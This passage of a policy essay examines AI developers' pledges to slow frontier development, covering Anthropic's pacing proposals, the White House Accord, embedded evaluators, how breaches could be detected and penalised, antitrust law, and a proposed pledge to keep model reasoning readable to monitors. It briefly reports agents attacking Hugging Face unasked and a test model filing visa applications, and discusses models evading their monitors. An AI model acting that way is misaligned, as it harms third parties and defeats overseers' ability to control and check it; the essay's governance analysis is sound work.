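The petition might still help with fear, one of the two reasons that developers hold out. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Senior people at each of the leading labs now know that their counterparts elsewhere are worried too, and each side knows that the other is aware of this. If the developers face an assurance problem, this shared knowledge is part of what they lacked. The petition doesn't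 reduce the other reason, temptation, because a developer that knows a rival is worried can keep going in the hope that the rival might stop first. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Congress that the petition was "very important", according to notes reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. He declined to use the word "deceleration" but said OpenAI had talked about the need to pace development as models get more capable.

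### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety work.

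His three steps differ in how many others have to act. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second step requires frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

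The agreement among companies is the step that most resembles a conditional commitment. It roughly defines which companies would take part and what they would restrict, and the embedded evaluators could check compliance. But Amodei did not say how many companies would have to agree, or what Anthropic would do once they had. He noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

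The rival chief executives agreed quickly but were careful about what they agreed to. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI also saw a need to pace the frontier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote "we will do the same" about the evaluators, the one step that didn't depend on anyone else. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and promised nothing (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

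According to a Google scientist's comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was already on record as supporting the ability to slow down. Supporting that ability is different from stating when DeepMind would use it.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had gone further shortly before Amodei's essay. He wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). This reverses the order of a conditional commitment, since companies would slow down before a common rule existed.

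President Trump dismissed pacing as a gift to China and on 14 September called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech observed that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks after that rejection, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

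The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The AI task force that oversees the Accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). An Anthropic mishap had prompted its first action. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

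The Accord set no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

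Of the five parts, the Accord has a clear group and the beginnings of a check. All six companies signed the same terms with the same deadlines, so none of them had to go first. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not part of the Accord. The terms don't limit what the companies build or how fast, so they need no trigger to put such a limit into effect. They also need no terms of release, because a company can leave a voluntary agreement whenever it likes.

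The check may also be weak, because each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is reasonable, though Desai heads a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind and so has an interest in the answer.

The Accord shows that the government can get six rivals to sign a common text quickly. That would be useful for a legibility pledge, which also needs a common text. It is less clear that the companies would have signed a text that required them to give something up, or that this president would have invited them to sign one.

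### Fourteen days

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI designing and building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier more generally. He also described what Anthropic was already doing on its own.

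The most concrete measure is Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in which the company calls this an experiment and a "first small step". Anthropic also disclosed that it was holding back its next model, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January.

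*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) points out that the law Amodei wants would require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens the wait Anthropic will accept. Anthropic will accept 14 days while its rivals don't have to wait, and says it would accept another 46 to 76 if they did. This is a graded conditional commitment triggered by an act of Congress, though the company doesn't call it that.

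Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes that, once AI is improving itself, dangerous capabilities might be six generations of Claude away. The voluntary wait would then add 84 days in total, and the legal one 360 to 540. Only the legal wait comes near the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could make a large difference. Even these totals overstate the delay, because the wait applies only to the newest model and older models can keep doing research.

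### Whether the June offer still stands

In the November essay, Amodei also wrote that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Five months earlier, his company had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did.

Amodei's word "infeasible" is consistent with the June offer, which Favaro and Clark made conditional on verification systems that didn't exist. He may mean only that those systems still don't exist.

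Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The June conditions address only the first, because nobody would be getting ahead if every frontier developer, including the Chinese ones, had verifiably stopped. A universal pause would still delay cures for diseases, and it would be unnecessary if companies could build AI safely without one.

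The statements can be reconciled if Amodei was rejecting an open-ended halt, while Favaro and Clark had offered a slowdown or a temporary pause. His September essay supports this reading, since he also distinguished pacing from halting there. On this reading, the offer to slow down still stands and is close to what he now wants in law, but the offer to pause is in doubt. A rival deciding whether to stop in reliance on the June offer would have to weigh two staff members' forecast against the chief executive's later opinion that pausing is a bad idea, and would be sensible to give his opinion more weight. Anthropic could settle the matter by stating whether it would join a verified pause of, say, three months.

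Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, and it is in tension with the company's argument since February that a developer that stops alone leaves AI development to the least careful companies. Only Anthropic can report what it believes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the condition had been met.

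| Statement | Restriction | Group | Trigger | Check | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pledge, May | No capability work for K months | Researchers at seven labs | N signatures at every lab | Proof of employment only | After K months |
| Anthropic's offer, June | Slow down or pause, amount unstated | Developers at or near the frontier | Others verifiably do the same | Systems not yet built | None |
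| Employees' petition, July | None | 1,171 signatories | None | None | None |
| Amodei's first step, September | None on development; admit evaluators | Anthropic | None needed | The evaluators | None |
| Amodei's second step, September | Common standards and limits on pace | Frontier companies in democracies | Unstated | The evaluators | None |
| White House Accord, September | None on development; audits and controls | Six companies | None needed | Auditors the companies hire | Voluntary throughout |
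| Anthropic's waiting period, November | No use of a new model for capability research | Anthropic | A new frontier model | None specified | After 14 days |

### Embedded evaluators, adopted without a condition

Anthropic's main rival did adopt one of its measures, the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors given employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

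Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff at the evaluator METR have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

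Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic and took about nine weeks to announce the arrangements. If Anthropic had made its promise conditional on every frontier developer joining, it might still be waiting. The other four signatories of the White House Accord have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but that deadline doesn't explicitly cover employee-like access.

This is only weak evidence that going first works better than waiting for others, because the measure is a small burden. In the three-developer example, a developer that adopts the rule loses 4 and gains 3, so it won't adopt alone. If a company that admits evaluators loses only 1 and still gains 3, by catching problems early and reassuring the public, it comes out 2 ahead whatever its rivals do. It would then have reason to admit them even if no rival went first and no one signed a pledge.

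That explanation fits OpenAI's behaviour at least as well as the idea that Anthropic set an example. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. The company also had its own reasons to welcome outside scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It might have brought in evaluators by November anyway.

Anthropic's lead may still have affected the timing, and Amodei describes how it could have. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A legibility rule could spread this way too, if researchers cared enough about it to choose their employer because of it. But recruits can't easily see the internal design of an unreleased model from outside, as they can a company's evaluators.

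Going first also lets followers set their own terms. Anthropic gave one group deep access and a strong right to publish, while OpenAI brought in more groups, with defined scopes and possible delays. Both arrangements are reasonable, and METR now works inside both companies. In a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, however, small differences in wording could decide whether a design is allowed, so a company that promised to "do the same" could end up doing something quite different.

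The 14-day wait will be a better test of whether a leader can get others to follow, because it holds back Anthropic's research while its rivals continue theirs. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait before any law requires one, that would suggest that companies can be led to follow even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. If neither does, the result will be harder to interpret, because they might be unwilling to accept the disadvantage or might agree with Häggström that waiting 14 days achieves nothing.

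Amodei accepts that being ahead gives a company more power to improve its rivals' safeguards but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this means Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, which is not worthwhile if the safeguards are still far from adequate. A threshold pledge avoids this problem because a trailing company's signature is as useful as a leading company's.

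### Acting without the government

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to act without the government. The challenge is fair for steps that a company can take alone. OpenAI, for example, had halted one kind of training for two weeks in the summer without anyone's permission. Anthropic can now answer that it has admitted evaluators, adopted a waiting period and delayed its next model. But those steps are small by its own standards, and its reason for not taking larger ones alone is the one it gave in June.

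Sacks's challenge is less convincing for a joint slowdown, because competitors that agree to limit their own products may break antitrust law. Amodei asked for government support for this reason. The companies' critics are suspicious of that request too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure is driving a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also notes that the company calling for a slower race is winning it, and that in September it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That appeals to the leading company, but a trailing company could read it as a promise to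 keep it behind, and would want something in return for signing an agreement.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, dismissed Anthropic's offer as rhetoric. He has a good case, because no rival could tell from the wording what Anthropic would do, or when. The steps the company has taken since then are some evidence that its concern is sincere, but not that it would honour the offer, because it took them unconditionally and a pause would be a far greater sacrifice.

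Anthropic could answer Marcus more directly by turning the offer into an agreement that others can sign. The agreement would have to specify which companies must join, how long the pause would last and which inspections Anthropic would accept. Anthropic could then sign first, and would give up little unless its rivals signed too.

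## Checking the condition, enforcing the promise and antitrust law

A company that turns an offer like Anthropic's into a text others can sign must also decide who will collect the signatures, announce that the pledge has taken effect, look for breaches, impose penalties and end the restriction. These arrangements make the promise more believable to rivals, but most also make the agreement look more like a cartel.

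### Collecting signatures and declaring the trigger

A treaty's depositary does the first two jobs. The UN Secretary-General holds the ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect 90 days after Russia's ratification met the threshold. A law firm or a foundation could act as registrar for the three developers. The work is mostly clerical if the pledge leaves the registrar little to judge. For example, the pledge might count only signatures on an identical text, approved by each company's board and made without reservations.

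The developers also have to choose whether the registrar publishes signatures as they arrive. A public list with one name on it for months might discourage the other two companies from signing, as slow starts discouraged the students in Cason and colleagues' experiments. Keeping signatures sealed avoids that, but the public then can't see which company is holding out and pressure it to sign. In either case signatures should expire, because otherwise a developer that signed in January could be bound the following December by a rival that had waited for the moment that suited it best.

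A gap between the announcement and the start date gives inspectors time to record what each company is already doing. It also gives companies time to rush through whatever the rule is about to forbid, so the gap should be short.

### Detecting a secret breach

Once the pledge is in force, each of the three developers gets 5 if all comply. A developer that secretly breaks the rule while the others comply gets 6. Suppose inspectors find a breach with probability p, and the violator then pays a penalty F. Cheating has an expected payoff of 6 − pF, so the penalty deters it only if pF is greater than 1.

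If inspectors find half of breaches, the penalty must exceed 2. If they find one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10, which is twice what the whole pledge is worth to a developer.

Inspectors may also accuse an honest company. If they do so with probability q, complying yields 5 − qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With p at 50% and q at 10%, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 instead of 2, and an honest company would lose about 0.25 on average to false accusations. If the check is so poor that p and q are nearly equal, no reasonable penalty will work, because honest companies would be penalized almost as often as dishonest ones.

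Improving detection is therefore often an easier way to deter violations than raising the penalty. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) suggests a whistleblower programme that lets employees report violations to a trusted party such as a regulator. If the programme raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the necessary penalty would fall from 10 to 3.3. It might well have that effect, since a company can hide a model's design from its rivals more easily than from the people who build it.

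Inspectors also need to know that the model they examined is the one the company uses. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside auditors tested differed from the one OpenAI released. One remedy is to record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's internal numbers, which changes if anyone alters those numbers.

An inspector who finds a breach must be free to report it. OpenAI can ask its embedded evaluators to delay publication, and a delay meant to protect trade secrets could also conceal a breach. A pledge could deal with this by having the inspector tell the registrar within days that a signatory was in breach, and give the technical details only to an arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, if the company disputed the finding.

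### What a breach could cost

The simplest penalty for a violation is to release the other signatories from their commitments, but they may not want to use it. The other two developers do better by keeping the rule between themselves than by abandoning it, just as they do when a developer refuses to sign, so the violator may keep receiving a payoff of 6.

Forfeiting a deposit punishes a breach without hurting the innocent signatories. Each developer would place money with an escrow agent when it signed, and lose it if the arbitrator confirmed a breach. With a 20% chance of detection and no false accusations, the deposit would have to exceed five times the gain from a breach. That could be a lot for the smallest developer to tie up, although it would get the money back when the pledge ended. The forfeited money should not go to the other signatories, because they would then profit from accusations.

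The signatories could also sue for breach of contract. One developer's breach leaves each of the other two worse off by 3, so full compensation would be 6, which is enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection is above about 17%. To get it, they would have to persuade a court to put a monetary value on lost safety. They could write a sum into the pledge instead, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish rather than to estimate the loss, and can treat a forfeited deposit the same way. Breaches that are harder to detect require a larger penalty to deter, but contract law ties the penalty to the harm.

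Alaga and Schuett add that courts rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could break the agreement and pay. They suggest penalties tied to revenue and large enough to make that too expensive, but an American court might not enforce them.

A government could penalise violators much more heavily by refusing to buy from them, but if cheating produced the best model on the market, the government's own agencies would want that model. Cloud companies could cut off a violator's computing power, as Alaga and Schuett also suggest, but this would have little effect on a developer that owns its data centres.

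Publicizing a breach is the easiest and quickest penalty. It hurts a company that relies on its reputation to recruit, but it did not stop four leading developers from weakening or dropping their commitments to pause. It may be more effective when a company breaks a specific rule it has signed, because the company could not claim that it had only updated its policy.

### Alaga and Schuett's four versions

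Alaga and Schuett worked through many of these choices for a different restriction, a pause after tests show that a model is dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers are told about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
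4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a developer comply.

| Version | Who tells other developers | Who checks compliance | Cost of a breach | Who ends the pause |
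|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing test results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Public criticism | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Liability under the audit contract | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | Fines | The regulator |

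Voluntary pausing is almost impossible to enforce. Developers face pressure to publish their results and pause, but they have not promised anyone that they will. Alaga and Schuett warn that this pressure may fade, and they prefer any of the other three versions.

A pausing agreement creates a legal duty, but it relies on competitors to police each other, and they can't see inside each other's companies. They must also decide jointly when to restart. The developers whose models passed will usually want to resume before the one whose model failed, and a vote among competitors on the restart date raises its own antitrust concerns.

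In the third version, every developer signs a contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests their models, tells the other developers when one fails and gives permission to resume. Alaga and Schuett think this is close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept. Its main drawback is the power it gives to one organisation. Using several auditors would spread that power, but a developer that was behind might then welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up, and a leader might want to trigger a pause to delay its rivals.

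Legal requirements provide the strongest enforcement because a regulator can investigate and fine even companies that made no commitment. But they take time to pass, and developers may lobby to weaken them.

A legibility pledge would be easier to run than this scheme in one respect. The restriction applies for as long as the pledge lasts, so nobody has to decide during an emergency whether a test result is bad enough to stop work. The pledge could also end on a fixed date, so competitors wouldn't have to decide together when to lift the restriction. The mutual auditor still seems the best fit, because it can check whether each company is complying without revealing that company's designs to the others.

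### Why an enforceable pledge is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't offer a justification.

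A pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. After Anthropic's June offer, Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined the antitrust problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Felstead argues that the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague promise is hard to enforce or prosecute because its terms are hard to prove.

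The antitrust risk differs between the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. On Felstead's analysis, voluntary pausing raises little concern because each company decides alone. A formal pausing agreement could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. It instead applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised college football games, because sports teams have to agree on some rules for a league to exist. It still struck down the limits because they raised prices and reduced output. AI developers would struggle to argue that their products also depend on an agreement, since they already sell those products without a pledge.

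*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows that a safety argument can fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies can argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition is too dangerous for their industry. The usual argument for a pause is that a race between developers is making AI unsafe, which is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument.

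Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides, and private plaintiffs who can recover three times their losses.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to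 wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this exchange as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their evidence of an agreement looks weak, since Musk's reply was three words and no company had said how much it would slow down. A signed pledge with inspections and penalties would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

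### The condition as evidence of an agreement

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the antitrust risk by making commitments independently, without discussing them. This works for an unconditional promise but less well for one that depends on what rivals do, because rivals can see from the condition what the company wants in return.

In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker made its own arrangement with the retailer on the understanding that its competitors would go along too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this amounted to an agreement among the toy makers themselves. The case is an awkward precedent for AI developers, because separate contracts with an auditor that take effect only when every developer has signed would have the same structure. Safety is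 a better motive than keeping products out of cheaper shops, but motive would not change whether there was an agreement.

Early signers could also face legal trouble before the pledge takes effect. The Federal Trade Commission, a federal antitrust agency, treats an invitation to collude as unlawful even if the rival declines it. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to signal the terms on which the company would end a price war. Signing may therefore cost more than ordinary legal fees, and a bonus for signatories of a failed pledge would have to cover the extra cost too.

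The law also limits what signatories can do to outsiders. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to avoid retaliating against companies that don't take part. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because governments threatened outsiders with a trade ban. But competing companies that agreed to deny an outsider chips or computing power could face a separate antitrust claim for organising a boycott.

### Is a rule about reasoning a limit on output?

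A legibility rule is easier to defend legally than a pause because it wouldn't limit how many models a company releases, when it releases them or what it charges. In that respect it resembles a product standard, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that agreeing on a standard implies agreeing not to make some products, but that safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps companies from using them to exclude rivals. The steel companies in that case lost after packing a meeting to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of a fire safety code.

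The developers could also defend a legibility rule by arguing that it would better inform customers, a defense the *Professional Engineers* decision leaves open. A bank that uses AI agents may want to know why an agent moved money, but it can't easily tell how readable a supplier's model is. A common standard would let it compare products with more confidence. If the developers instead argued that customers would choose cheaper, unreadable models and that this would be dangerous, they would be repeating the engineers' mistake of attacking competition itself.

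A plaintiff would have a good reply to the argument about customers. Under the rule of reason, a restraint can still fail if a less restrictive measure would bring the same benefit. A certificate for readable models would inform the bank while leaving developers free to sell unreadable ones. But a certificate would not solve the problem the rule is meant to address, because an uncontrollable model also endangers people other than the customer who chose it.

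The rule might also suppress innovation, because it would forbid a design that could make models cheaper or more capable. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told a federal inquiry on cooperation between competitors that a collaboration should be judged by whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example through restricted output, exclusion or suppressed innovation, rather than by whether competitors formally coordinate. That approach would help developers share safety tests, but it is less helpful to a ban on neuralese, particularly if neuralese turned out to save customers a lot of money.

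In 1969 American car makers settled a government antitrust lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. AI developers who agreed to a ban would be holding back something they considered dangerous, whereas pollution controls protected the public. Still, the case shows that companies can be sued for agreeing to slow a technology, even if they never agree on prices or quantities.

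A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a legibility rule that left developers free to compete in every other way. It would be more suspicious if the same document also restricted release dates or the pace of research. Developers that want both kinds of restriction should consider putting them in separate agreements, so that a successful challenge to the limits on releases or research doesn't also invalidate the legibility rule.

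### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

But Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers that together had more than 90% of European sales. The makers had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to the environment as well as buyers' savings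 on electricity.

That is a closer parallel to a legibility rule than any of the American cases, since nearly a whole industry agreed to give up a type of product for the sake of people other than its buyers. The comparison is weaker on the benefit to customers, because buyers of an efficient machine could expect to recover the higher price through lower bills, while the benefit of a readable model is much harder to measure. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance.

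### Getting permission from the agencies

The easiest way to reduce the antitrust risk in the United States is for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain what they would allow. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them (American Action Forum, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*). On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

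Several submissions bear on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for specific guidance on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed safe harbours for collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. Neither safe harbour would help a legibility pledge much. The pledge is meant to include every frontier developer, so its members' combined share would almost certainly exceed both limits if the agencies counted only frontier models.

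A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a particular plan. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety.

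Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and argues that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the talk of a waiver implies. This is easiest to accept for the kinds of cooperation that Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, such as joint testing and information sharing, because they don't require anyone to hold back a product. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty still discourages such work.

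Guidance and letters describe how the federal agencies intend to act, but they don't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. The subscribers who sued in September could have done so even if the Justice Department had approved everything the companies said.

### Government mediation or a waiver

Amodei also asked the government to mediate between the companies. The waiver he wanted would cover only certain conversations, so it would let the developers negotiate a pledge but might not protect the pledge itself. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

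*FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies write the rules. A legibility pledge could partly address it by letting any developer join on the same terms and giving the signatories no say over who enters the market.

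Existing law also gives the president a stronger tool than a waiver. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when it finds a possible threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Section 708 would suit a legibility pledge well, because officials would supervise the meetings and the protection would extend to private lawsuits. But the president would have to want the agreement, and Trump has rejected the idea of pacing.

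### Exemption or mandate

Congress could protect an agreement by exempting it from antitrust law. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. Congress was still working on that bill in early December. An exemption would make a pledge safer to sign, but developers could still refuse.

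Congress could instead require the restriction. As Felstead points out, complying with a legal mandate is not a conspiracy among competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A mandate also doesn't need a registrar or a threshold, and a holdout can't block it. The regulator can set fines according to the chance of detection, which a court enforcing a private contract generally can't do. In the three-developer example, a law that required all three to adopt the rule would give each of them 5, the same as a pledge that everyone signed and kept.

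In June Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A developer could comply with such a limit and still switch to neuralese, so the limit would not by itself keep reasoning readable.

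A pledge could still be useful before a law exists, because it would give legislators a text that companies had already accepted and inspectors had tried out. The pledge could also end automatically once an equivalent law took effect. But an American law would have limited reach over developers in China. Congress could address that by enacting a modest rule immediately and a stricter one that took effect only when China adopted an equivalent. The condition would then bind governments, and companies would have to obey the law.

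## What a conditional legibility pledge would ask of its signatories

The restriction in a legibility pledge could take at least four forms. An architecture rule would ban designs that reason in neuralese. A training rule would ban training that makes a model's written reasoning look good to overseers. A results rule would ban the use of any model that can misbehave without its monitor noticing. A disclosure rule would only require each company to publish measurements of how monitorable its models are.

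Signatories to a conditional pledge have to know whether they are keeping it, as they would with a unilateral promise, but they also have to agree on whether a rival is keeping it. A rival's breach may release them, and in a staged pledge its compliance may trigger a stricter rule. Someone therefore has to be able to give a yes-or-no answer about the rival's compliance, preferably before the rival has gained much by cheating.

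| Rule | What a signatory gives up | When compliance is known | Easiest way around it | Precise enough for a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Designs that reason at length outside text | Before training | Let models pass vectors to each other | Yes, if it sets a number |
| Training | Rewarding or penalising what the reasoning says | During training, from internal records | Shape the reasoning indirectly | No |
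| Results | Using a model that can evade its monitor | After training | Test the model half-heartedly | Only with an agreed test |
| Disclosure | Keeping the measurements private | On the publication date | Choose flattering tests | Yes for publication, no for the scores |

### Banning a design

A ban on neuralese has to define it. *What is neuralese?* defines it as a model feeding vectors, instead of text, back to itself. This definition is clear for extreme cases, but not for a design like the one reported for Astra, which still writes text.

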